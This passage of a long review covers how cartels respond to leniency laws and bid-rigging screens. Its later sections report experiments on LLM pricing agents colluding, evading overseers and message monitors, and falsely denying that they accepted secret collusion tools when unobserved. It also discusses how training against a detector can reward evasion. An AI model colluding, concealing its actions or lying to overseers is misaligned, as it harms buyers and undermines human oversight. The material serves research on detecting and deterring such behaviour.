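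Other results fit the idea of coordination better. The changes were larger in concentrated industries, in those with similar products, and in those where the authorities had recently caught a cartel. After the foreign laws, profitability fell only slightly at firms that spoke more about their products, but fell a lot at firms that didn't. Firms did not reveal more about their contracts with suppliers, information that would have interested investors but been less useful to competitors. *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, an earlier draft by Bourveau and colleagues, also reported that firms wrote less about their competitive position, information that might have helped the authorities.

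Bourveau and colleagues accept that some firms may still have had innocent reasons, such as wanting to attract customers or to show that they had nothing to hide. They also had to use industry categories that contain many more firms than a typical cartel. They conclude that their results cannot show how common collusion is.

If firms did coordinate in this way, they chose a method that was easier to see but harder to punish. Antitrust officials can read the public contracts and transcripts. Bourveau and colleagues found signs that officials read them more often after the foreign laws, and that cartels were more likely to be discovered where executives talked more about products. But an authority can't simply forbid this openness, because investors benefit from it and securities rules encourage it.

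Operators of AI agents would face a similar difficulty. A ban on private messages between bidders would not stop an agent from announcing future prices to its customers, and its competitors could read the announcement too. An operator could forbid announcements that are of no use to customers, but many would be useful to both customers and competitors.

### Whether buyers gained overall

Prices and margins, which both fell, best indicate the overall effect because they reflect undiscovered cartels and whatever replaced the ones that broke up. Dong and colleagues' average includes firms that merged, and Bourveau and colleagues found lower margins and producer prices in US industries more exposed to foreign leniency laws. In the years these studies cover, buyers probably paid less on average, even after many firms had adapted.

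An average can hide markets where buyers did worse, such as those with the stable cartels that Harrington and Chang describe. Firms also earn less from the substitutes than they would have from a safe cartel, or they would have used the substitutes earlier, but buyers don't necessarily lose less. For example, a firm that takes over a competitor has to pay for the shares, lawyers and bankers, which reduces its profit without lowering its prices.

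Mergers could also cause harm for longer than these studies cover. A cartel that raises prices by 20% for six years costs buyers about as much as a merger that raises them by 4% for thirty. Dong and colleagues' data end in 2012, within a few years of many of the leniency laws, and none of the studies compares the total harm from mergers, shareholdings, public signals and surviving cartels with the harm that leniency prevented. Leniency therefore looks beneficial in the short run, but its long-run net effect is unknown.

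## What suspected bid-riggers did when told how they had been spotted

In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) identified construction firms in Japan whose bids looked rigged and wrote to some of them, explaining the test they had failed. They then compared these firms' later bids with those of similar firms that got no letter. This gives more direct evidence of how firms respond than studies of leniency laws do. Those laws applied to every cartel in a country at once, so economists had to infer firms' responses from company accounts and share purchases.

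The firms were bidding for projects from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which runs about 9,000 construction auctions a year, worth around $17 billion. There was good reason to suspect collusion in this industry. An earlier study, *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022), examined about 42,000 national government auctions and found more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 projects.

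### A screen based on near-ties

The ministry marks the quality of each firm's proposal and divides that mark by the price to get a score. The highest score wins, provided the price does not exceed a secret reserve price.

The screen uses auctions in which two firms almost tied. A competitive firm should win about half of its near-ties, because if it lost most of them, it could win many more contracts by improving its score very slightly, at almost no cost. This applies to expensive, high-quality firms as well as cheap, low-quality ones, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have bid the same price on average.

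A cartel can break this pattern when it chooses a low-quality firm to win. The better firms then have to bid much higher to make sure they lose. In the example below, the reserve price is 100.

| Bid | Price | Quality mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen winner | 95 | 120 | 1.263 |
| Chosen loser, valid bid | 99 | 125 | 1.263 (just below the winner) |
| Chosen loser, bid above the reserve price | 101 | 100 | 0.990 |

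With a bid of 99, the loser almost ties with the winner but asks for 4% more. If this happens often, narrow losers will have higher prices on average, and the firms will fail the screen.

A second test compares the scores of firms that almost tied for the lowest price. These scores should be equal on average. But when a cartel chooses a high-quality firm to win, the weaker firms often bid just above that firm's price, perhaps out of caution, and get much lower scores.

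Kawai and Nakabayashi tried both tests on Nippo, a large paving company that Japan's competition authority had caught rigging bids for highway work. Before the investigation, narrow losers in Nippo's ministry auctions bid 3.7% more than the winner on average. Afterwards the gap was 0.2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The letters

Kawai and Nakabayashi tested the bids of just over 4,000 firms from April 2015 to March 2017. Of these firms, 1,143 failed at least one test, but many could have failed by chance. The researchers then inspected a graph of each firm's bids and kept the 240 clearest cases. They estimate that fewer than 2% of these were false alarms, assuming their visual check worked at least as well as picking the most extreme test results.

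They sorted the 240 firms into 26 groups whose members often bid against one another, then matched similar groups into 13 pairs. In each pair, they randomly chose one group to receive letters. On 12 February 2019 they wrote to 107 firms, leaving 133 as controls.

The letter explained the screen using Nippo's graphs, then showed the firm its own graphs and pointed out the resemblance. It listed the auctions used in the analysis and asked whether such screens could help the firm comply with antitrust law. About a third of the firms replied.

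### What changed after the letters

The suspicious price gap almost disappeared among the firms that received letters, but shrank only a little among the controls.

| Measure | Letter firms, before | Letter firms, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price gap between narrow losers and winners | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Score gap between firms with almost the lowest price | −0.030 | −0.001 | −0.024 | −0.015 |

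A gap of 0.020 means narrow losers bid 2% more than the winner. The gaps would probably have shrunk somewhat even without the letters, because the researchers chose these firms for their unusually large gaps in part of the "before" period. The controls indicate roughly how much.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, Kawai and Nakabayashi recalculated it for all 704 ways their procedure could have assigned the letters. If the letters had no effect, the result from the real assignment should look like any other. For the price gap, that result was at the 4.8th percentile, so fewer than one assignment in twenty produced such a large extra fall.

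Winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price in both groups, and the quality of the winning proposals did not change significantly. If the firms had begun to compete, winning bids should have dropped, as they usually do when a cartel breaks up.

After the letters, losing bidders in the treated groups more often bid above the reserve price, where a bid cannot win. The increase was at the 96th percentile of the randomisation test. The quality marks of losing bids also fell, but this is hardly separate evidence, because the ministry gives bids above the reserve price the lowest mark of 100 or records no mark.

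### Why this looks like concealment

The last row of the bidding example shows how such a bid evades the screen. The loser raises its price from 99 to 101, which moves its score from a near-tie to 22% below the winner's. The screen compares only close bids, so the suspicious bid no longer counts. The chosen firm still wins at 95, and the ministry pays as much as before.

A cartel could also pass the test by lowering the winning price, but that would cost it money, and changing the quality of proposals is difficult in the short term. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that bidding above the reserve price was therefore the natural way to adapt, and call the new pattern "a more blatant form of collusion".

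Bidding too high to win is more blatant because the firm has effectively stopped competing. The US Department of Justice lists qualified firms that don't bid among the signs of bid-rigging. By evading one screen, the firms made themselves easier to catch with another. The buyer benefits only if someone runs the second screen and acts on the result.

An earlier draft of *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2023) contains further evidence that the 2024 version leaves out. Kawai and Nakabayashi compared how much work narrow winners and narrow losers had recently won. Under competition the amounts should be equal, but among the treated firms, narrow winners had less recent work both before and after the letters. This would make sense if the firms were still taking turns. However, the difference was visible for only three of the six periods they tried, and they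 judged it from graphs without reporting a significance test.

### How far to trust this reading

The evidence that bidding changed at all is moderately strong. The main effect was significant at the 1% level in the 2023 draft, where Kawai and Nakabayashi measured how clearly each gap differed from zero. When they measured the size of the gap instead, they got the weaker 4.8% result. The second test's result was in the expected direction but only at the 72.3rd percentile, so more than a quarter of the possible assignments gave a result at least as strong. When the two tests were combined, 6.39% of assignments gave a more extreme result than the real one.

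The evidence for concealment depends heavily on the bids above the reserve price. In *Firm Response to Analysis of Bidding Data*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2019) registered the experiment in advance with three main outcomes: the winning bid, the number of bidders and the "bidding pattern". Bids above the reserve price are part of the bidding pattern, but so are many other possible changes, which makes a chance finding more likely. An honest firm can also bid above a secret reserve price by mistake, though it is harder to see why a letter would make such mistakes more common.

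Steady prices don't prove that every cartel survived, either. The experiment had only 13 groups on each side, so it could have missed a small fall in winning bids, or a few firms that stopped colluding. Some of the 240 firms may never have colluded. The screen uses all the losing bids in a firm's auctions, so an honest firm that often bids against a cartel could fail because of its rivals' bids. Still, if collusion had ended in most of the treated groups, prices would probably have shown some sign of it.

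The letters also put little pressure on the firms. In Japan, bid-rigging can bring fines of up to 10% of affected sales and up to three years in prison, but the letters came from two economists who threatened no penalty. Most of the firms were small, with perhaps 55 to 80 employees on average, so whoever read the letter may have worked closely with the people who set the bids.

*A Field Experiment on Anticompetitive Behavior*, a summary of a completed project in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, concludes that firms involved in organised wrongdoing can't be expected to correct themselves and that strict official punishment is necessary. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because no group of firms received a letter threatening punishment.

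Another Japanese experiment did emphasise penalties. Sasaki and Kunii (2025), in *Do informational nudges effectively enhance the legal compliance of fertiliser companies?*, worked with a national regulator to send messages to fertiliser companies, including warnings about fines and imprisonment. The share of companies that filed their reports on time rose by at least 5.7 percentage points from 70.3%. But a cartel has much more to lose by obeying the law than a company does by filing a report, and it can hide a violation more easily than a company can hide a missing report.

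### What happened after press exposure

Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast their result with two financial scandals in which conduct improved after newspaper reports. The first involved NASDAQ, a US stock market where dealers quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. Investors pay the difference, called the spread. At the time, dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in many stocks they avoided odd eighths, which kept the spread from falling below 25 cents.

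The SEC, the US securities regulator, later found that dealers had widely followed this convention until late May 1994 and had sometimes harassed those who broke it. Dealers regularly used odd eighths for the same stocks on Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors, so the convention did not simply reflect the cost of trading.

On 26 and 27 May 1994, newspapers reported research by the economists Christie and Schultz that suggested collusion. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting prices in odd eighths much more often on 27 May, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day.

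The sudden change is well documented only for a few heavily traded stocks, and others may not have followed. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, cites several studies that found no such reaction in the other stocks Christie and Schultz had examined, or in a larger sample of 300. Benston, whom the dealers' association had hired in 1995 to review the original research, also doubts that the dealers managed to widen spreads by colluding.

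The second scandal concerned LIBOR, an interest rate based on banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow from one another. A bank could look healthier by reporting too low a rate, and on 29 May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks seemed to be doing so. Monticini and Thornton (2013), in *The Effect of Underreporting on LIBOR Rates*, compared LIBOR with the interest that banks paid on large deposits. By mid-2007, LIBOR had fallen by about 0.055 percentage points relative to the deposit rate. It later recovered, which they interpret as the end of the underreporting.

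The recovery was slow, however. The three-month rate jumped back on 3 December 2008 and the one-month rate on 11 March 2009, six and nine months after the newspaper report. On 17 November, before either rate had recovered, the British Bankers' Association published a draft document requiring banks to audit how they arrived at their rates. The 2008 financial crisis was also disrupting lending, and the three-month rate rose well past its earlier level before falling back a year later. The audits or the crisis may have mattered more than the article.

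Firms in both scandals faced legal action as well as bad publicity. *Did Nasdaq Market Makers Implicitly Collude?* (Christie and Schultz, 1995) describes the Justice Department investigation that followed the news about NASDAQ, and Benston reports that investors' class action ended in a $925 million settlement. In the LIBOR case, according to *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, regulators opened formal investigations soon after the first allegations, and penalties eventually approached $9 billion.

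### When it helps to reveal the test

Kawai and Nakabayashi's 2023 draft advises regulators to be careful about sharing detailed evidence with firms that could easily hide it. The argument for sharing it is that a firm may stop colluding once it realises that others can detect it. Both effects are plausible, and differences between the three cases could explain which one was stronger.

| | Letters in Japan | NASDAQ | LIBOR |
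|---|---|---|---|
| Who learned of the suspicion | The firms themselves | The public | The public |
| Official investigation | None linked to the letters | Yes | Yes |
| Could firms remove the warning sign and keep the gain? | Yes, by having losers bid too much | Only partly | Hardly |
| Main response | A new bidding pattern at the same prices | Narrower spreads in some leading stocks | Rates recovered months later |

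The amount of detail doesn't seem to explain the difference. Christie and Schultz identified exactly which quotes looked suspicious, yet dealers in several leading stocks responded by narrowing their spreads.

It may matter more whether the warning sign was part of the misconduct or a side effect of it. While NASDAQ dealers avoided odd eighths, spreads could not narrow to an eighth. Once they used all the eighths, smaller spreads became possible. A bank that reported too low a rate could make its figure look normal only by reporting a higher one. In Japan, the price gap was a side effect of how cartels arranged their losing bids, so they could remove it without lowering the winning price.

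Concealment cost the Japanese cartels almost nothing, so in the earlier choice model e was close to 1 and c close to 0. Hiding is then worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of getting caught, even slightly. The letters may also have lowered c, because the firms no longer had to guess what to hide.

Disclosure is therefore most likely to stop misconduct when the warning sign is part of the harm and the offenders expect someone to act. It is most likely to lead them to hide the misconduct when the sign is only a by-product, an easy substitute is available, and the disclosure is private and carries no penalty. These conditions come from only three cases, which differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much each condition matters.

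Detection methods do not always have to be secret. The safe tests described earlier are designed for firms that know the rules. A regulator can also reveal that it is watching without saying when. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), a proposed settlement with 24 NASDAQ dealers, would require each firm to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week. Traders would know that the taping system existed but not when it was recording them, though they could still arrange to talk somewhere else.

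Another option is to give the evidence to the buyer. Kawai, Kono and Nakabayashi (2024), in *How Municipalities Respond to Evidence of Bid-Rigging*, registered an experiment to send letters about suspected cartels to officials and legislators in 28 Japanese municipalities and compare them with 27 others. A buyer can change its auctions, which may achieve more than a warning. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids fell significantly when the ministry began to include subjective quality marks in its scores. Their explanation is that these marks made it harder for cartel members to monitor one another.

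Operators of AI agents face a similar choice about how much to reveal. An operator that tells an agent exactly which bids raised an alarm gives it much the same information as the letters gave the Japanese firms. The operator could instead say only that it checks bids, without disclosing the test or the timing. But if the test comes from published research, the agent's underlying model may have been trained on descriptions of it.

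## Whether AI agents stop colluding when they are watched and penalised

An AI agent whose model stays fixed can respond to a detector only through what it reads while working, such as a warning in its instructions, a notice of a fine or a drop in its profits. Researchers have tried all three on LLM agents in simulated markets and games. Collusion often fell, but sometimes the agents had also lost the means to collude, or the researchers measured only one kind of collusion. Agents whose models learn under monitoring can adapt in other ways.

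### An overseer that also cut off the conversation

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market in which five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. The sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could usually message one another once a round.

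In some sessions, another LLM agent, the overseer, rated the messages for collusion, and the sellers' instructions warned that colluders would lose their trading licences. In others, the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers whose profit margins were too low.

| Conditions | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messaging with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
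| Messaging under pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messaging with both | $96.16 | $450 |
| No messaging | $87.71 | $613 |

The average price was $4.28 lower with an overseer, but lost communication, rather than deterrence, might explain about two thirds of the difference. Once the overseer gave the messages its highest score, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Sellers that could never message one another charged $2.81 less on average than those that could. The remaining $1.47 of the difference could be chance.

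To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group of sellers with the warning but no message limit, and another with the limit but no warning. Agrawal and colleagues also had a model score the sellers' private reasoning, and signs of coordination declined in later rounds under the overseer. The decline could mean that the sellers feared the penalty or that they could no longer agree on prices. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate in ways that would attract less attention.

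There was also little collusion to deter. The average price of $90.52 had a 95% confidence interval of $88.06 to $92.87, so it was not clearly above the competitive price. Sellers that could message asked higher prices than sellers that couldn't, but they sold less and made less money overall.

The overseer made almost no difference when the sellers were under pressure for profit. According to the chief executive's note, management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades, so a seller could protect itself by refusing to sell at low prices, whatever the others did. Judging by their profits, these sellers traded only about 23 of a possible 150 lots. Agrawal and colleagues accept that the sellers may have held out for high prices without colluding. In that case, an overseer reading their messages would have found little evidence of collusion.

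### A warning, a hidden charge and a new competitor

The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested could interact only through prices, not messages. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) describes that work and repeats part of it with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. In the cautious version, they told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the aggressive version, they suggested trying risky prices and noted that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. GPT-4 agents charged much more under the cautious version. When the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war, the agent charged more than before, so fear of retaliation seems to have helped keep prices high.

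Garra tried three interventions in a market with the same benchmark prices as Lee and Park's, about 1.47 for competition and 1.92 for full collusion. The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds, with the number of runs above the competitive benchmark in brackets.

| Intervention | Cautious instructions | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (7 of 7) | 1.40 (2 of 7) |
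| Warning | 1.58 (6 of 7) | 1.45 (4 of 7) |
| Hidden charge | 1.51 (3 of 7) | 1.43 (2 of 7) |
| New competitor | 1.33 (0 of 7) | 1.29 (0 of 7) |

The warning said that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. Although no penalty followed, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price when agents had the cautious instructions. This is fairly good evidence of deterrence, because the agents could still do everything they could before. Under the aggressive instructions, the average price was slightly higher with the warning than without it, but with seven runs per group this may be chance.

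The charge rose with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents never learned that it existed and saw only their profit after it was deducted. Garra searched their notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Some notes still described stable coordination with the competitor, but at around $1.47, the competitive price. A detector that read only the notes could have flagged agents that were not harming buyers.

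The new competitor was a program that picked random prices between about 1.43 and 1.52. With three sellers, the competitive benchmark for the two agents fell to 1.39, and both groups priced below that. The agents had lost much of their opportunity to collude, because one of the three sellers did not react to anything they did. This effect differs from deterrence, and a regulator could reproduce it only by bringing a real seller into the market.

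The size of these effects is uncertain. Garra ran the cautious instructions 21 times without any intervention, and prices exceeded the competitive benchmark in 16 of those runs. The comparison above uses only the seven runs with the same currency scale as the later tests, and prices exceeded the benchmark in all seven. If those seven were high by chance, the interventions look more effective than they were.

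### Fixed fines against damages

Garra based the charge on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. According to Garra, fixed fines alone don't change a cartel's long-run price in this model. Damages, which grow with the overcharge, do lower it, and raising either the damages or the chance of detection lowers it further.

The table shows why. It uses the demand curve from these experiments to calculate what each of two sellers would earn per round from 100 potential customers if both kept charging the same price. On average, the fixed fine costs a colluding seller 5 per round, and the damages cost it 60% of the overcharge. The last column applies Garra's formula.

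| Price | No penalty | Fixed fine | Damages | Garra's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| 1.77 | 32.1 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 23.9 | 17.7 |

The fixed fine is the same at every collusive price, so 1.92 remains the cartel's best price unless the expected fine exceeds 11.4, in which case the cartel would gain nothing at any price. The fine also makes mild collusion pointless, since a cartel charging 1.60 now earns less than competing sellers do. With damages, the penalty rises with the price, so the best price drops to about 1.77.

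Garra's charge lowers the best price further, to about 1.65, because the assumed chance of detection also rises with the price. But two sellers at 1.65 would earn about a fifth more than competing sellers. Collusion is therefore still profitable under the charge, so something else must explain the drop to 1.51. The agents may have tried high prices, found them less rewarding than before and settled on lower ones without finding the best price under the charge. A more capable model might find that price.

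The charge also limits concealment, because a seller can avoid it only by overcharging less or, as with the regret audits, by misreporting its costs.

### Written bans and enforced sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban with actual penalties in a larger experiment. It simulated markets in which two firms decided how much to produce of two products. Earlier research had shown that LLM agents tend to divide such markets, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers ran each set of rules 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs.

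One group of firms had no rules. Another received a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third group, a program monitored production and market shares and could impose penalties, starting with a warning. The next penalties were fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and persistent offenders could be suspended from the market. Every round, the firms read a notice explaining their status and how to recover from a penalty.

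| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

The ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score for all six combinations of models. They were also applied in practice. Firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and 427 fines in total.

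This is the strongest evidence here that penalties can change what agents do, but it concerns only one kind of collusion. The score measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. Two firms could have kept it low by both producing less while still dividing each product as competing firms would. Buyers would still have paid too much, but the score would have improved. The program that imposed the fines also looked for firms that changed their output in step or produced nearly equal amounts for several rounds, so it might have caught some of these schemes, but the score would not have reflected them.

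The firms' profits fell by 16% compared with the group without rules, but this doesn't show whether they stopped colluding. Profits were measured after fines, so some of the lost money went to the regulator rather than to buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and they chose the size of the fines and other settings partly by testing which versions reduced severe market division. The experiment shows that the sanctions deterred market division, but whether the firms moved to another form of collusion is unknown. Total output or the prices buyers paid would be a better guide to that than the score.

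### High prices with nothing to hide

An agent needs to disguise its collusion only if the detector would otherwise recognise it. Lee and Park tested whether the models that set the highest prices also gave misleading accounts of their reasoning. For each model, they compared the causes mentioned in its written reasoning, such as a rival's price or the model's own profit, with the causes that statistical tests found in the price data.

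Of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the most accurate account, scoring 0.94 out of 1. It also charged more than the competitive price, scoring 0.56 on the collusion scale with one rival and 0.27 with two. Accuracy and collusion were not significantly related across the nine models in the two-seller market, but nine models are too few to rule out a relationship.

GPT-5 would therefore have passed a check for inaccurate reasoning, despite its high prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly about cooperating but gave a poor account of what its prices responded to. The paper's title says that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect collusion", which goes too far given how openly Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Lee and Park didn't add an overseer or a penalty, so their agents had no particular reason to hide anything.

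High prices may not come from coordination. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, looked for the threat of retaliation that holds a cartel together. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one has to drop to 1.63. A rival interested only in its current profit would cut its price to about 1.74. If the rival instead drops to 1.63 or lower, the first seller gains less from its cut and may even end up worse off, which could discourage it from undercutting in future.

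Among nine untrained pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reacted strongly enough to count as punishing the price cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Some other agents charged high prices without threatening to punish cuts. Tran and Yu also multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference to a seller that understands the market. Results changed in six of the seven cases they tried with their own instructions. These agents seem to have followed rough rules based on the particular numbers they were given.

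Tran and Yu found that an agent's prices tended to follow a rival's previous price even when the agent cared only about the current round and so had no reason to punish anyone. This complicates the evidence from Fish and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in their agents and took it as a sign of punishment. However, Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, the main model in Fish and colleagues' study, and their one-round price cuts could miss agents that punish only repeated undercutting.

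What agents wrote was also a poor guide to how they behaved. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but didn't retaliate when a rival cut its price. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate.

An agent that adds too large a markup has no scheme to give up or conceal. A warning about collusion may have no effect on it, and a detector that looks for agreements or punishment will find nothing, even though customers pay as much as they would under collusion. An operator could fix the problem by checking prices and correcting the agent's instructions. So if prices don't change under a stricter message detector, the agents aren't necessarily hiding collusion.

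### Accepting a secret advantage

Pricing experiments rarely show when an agent decides to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) made that decision explicit in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Their main test used Liar's Bar, a four-player game in which players bluff about their cards and challenge one another's claims. The researchers offered a player a tool to share with a partner, either a private message channel or secret strategic hints, and said openly that it was unfair to the other players.

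Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. But when the description didn't mention the unfairness, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

In tests with four small open models, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims about 31% of the time, compared with 98% without one. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game.

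Zeng and Rudzicz also added ethical concerns to the offer, and then a warning of penalties such as disqualification or lost points. The larger models mostly refused once the offer raised ethical concerns, with acceptance rates between 0% and 16%, which left few acceptances for the warning to prevent. Three small models were less easily deterred.

| Model offered the private channel | Ethical concerns | Ethical concerns and penalties |
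|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95% | 51% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62% | 33% |

For these models, the threat roughly halved acceptance. That looks like deterrence, since the tool and its benefits were the same. However, one larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, accepted the hints 52% of the time when the offer mentioned penalties, but never when it mentioned only ethics.

### When an evaluator can see the choice

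A further test used newer models, all from 2026. Some offers said an outside evaluator could inspect the player's choice, some said it could not, and some didn't mention an evaluator. The table shows selected acceptance rates, each based on 50 offers.

| Model and offer | No evaluator mentioned | Evaluator can see | Evaluator cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hints described as unfair | 68% | 36% | 68% |
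| GPT-5.5, hints described as unfair | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, channel described as unfair | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, channel described neutrally | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, channel described neutrally | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the hints about half as often when the evaluator could see its choice, and as often as usual when the evaluator couldn't, as would be expected if observation deterred it. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the hints whenever an evaluator was mentioned, perhaps because it took this as a sign of a test. When the offer didn't call the channel unfair, observation had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not have seen anything to hide. The results varied with the exact phrasing, especially for Claude Opus 5, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

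Zeng and Rudzicz then asked players that had accepted a neutrally described tool whether they had accepted it. The observer could check the record of the decision in only some cases. In 456 reports, players falsely denied accepting the tool 72 times, and in 65 of those cases they also chose to keep it. All but about two of the denials came when the observer could not check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 made more than two thirds of the denials, while Claude Opus 5 made none.

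These denials are the clearest sign of concealment in these experiments, but they hide a past decision and do not show that the agents could collude unnoticed afterwards. When the observer couldn't check, Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so it was not covering up collusion in particular. The two OpenAI models made such denials only about the collusive tools.

Heavier penalties did not consistently lead to more concealment. In some cases, players would lose ten points if the observer established that they had accepted the tool. For the private channel, when the observer had no record to check, this penalty raised the share of false denials from 13% to 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered it from 47% to 13% for GPT-5.5. Each figure is based on only 15 reports. Access to the record made a much larger and more consistent difference, which suggests that operators should keep their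 own logs of what agents accept and do rather than rely on asking them.

Newer models may behave differently again. None of these experiments tested Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after Opus 5 and turned down every chance to join a cartel in Andon Labs' vending tests. Most of the models that faced an overseer or a fine, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025, so their failures to hide collusion are weak evidence about what a current model would do.

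## What happens when a detector's verdict is used to train the model

The models behind the agents in those experiments did not change, so the agents could respond only to what they read during the task. Training changes the model itself. If a developer rewards a model for passing the detector, the model may become less inclined to collude or better at avoiding detection, and both changes earn the same reward.

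The likelihood of each change depends on what people do with the verdict. An operator can block a flagged action. A developer can discard a finished model that raises too many alarms, or can include the verdict in the score that the model is trained to increase. These uses put very different amounts of pressure on the model to avoid being flagged.

### Blocking an action

A detector that only blocks actions leaves the model unchanged. If the operator's software rejects a pricing agent's cartel proposal, the agent will be no better at getting past the detector in later tasks, but it may try again within the same task. If the detector flags 90% of open proposals and the agent makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The operator can prevent these retries by ending the task after the first alarm.

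The verdict can also enter training later by accident. If a developer trains a new model on records of profitable work that the detector did not flag, some of those records will contain schemes it missed.

### Choosing between finished models

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that using a detector to choose between finished models is much safer than training against it. In MacDermott's example, a developer has many ideas for training a model, but 90% of them produce a misaligned one, meaning a model with aims the developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%.

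The developer could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, so that a small change would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned. Training will then probably make the small change, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. He accepts that this part is a judgement about how training tends to go and can't be proved from the numbers.

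He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Alice stops people in the street, asks them to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts the offer on a poster, so a passer-by who speaks no French can look up the translation before reaching him.

Choosing between models has limits too. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader of MacDermott's post also objected that the ideas on the list probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if four models fail and the fifth passes, the fifth is almost certainly a misaligned model that passed by luck. A developer should therefore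 keep count of the models it discards.

Developers usually look at which models scored well and try something similar next. MacDermott expects this to cause far fewer problems than training on the test, but agrees that it can still produce models that fit the test too closely.

### Penalising alarms during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and updates to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can subtract a penalty from the score whenever the detector raises an alarm. This penalty changes the model's behaviour through the updates, even if the model does not try to avoid penalties, unlike a fine imposed after training.

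In the example below, an agent scores 10 for open collusion, 9 for covert collusion and 6 for honest work. The detector flags 90% of open collusion, 20% of covert collusion and 2% of honest work. The table shows the average score after penalties.

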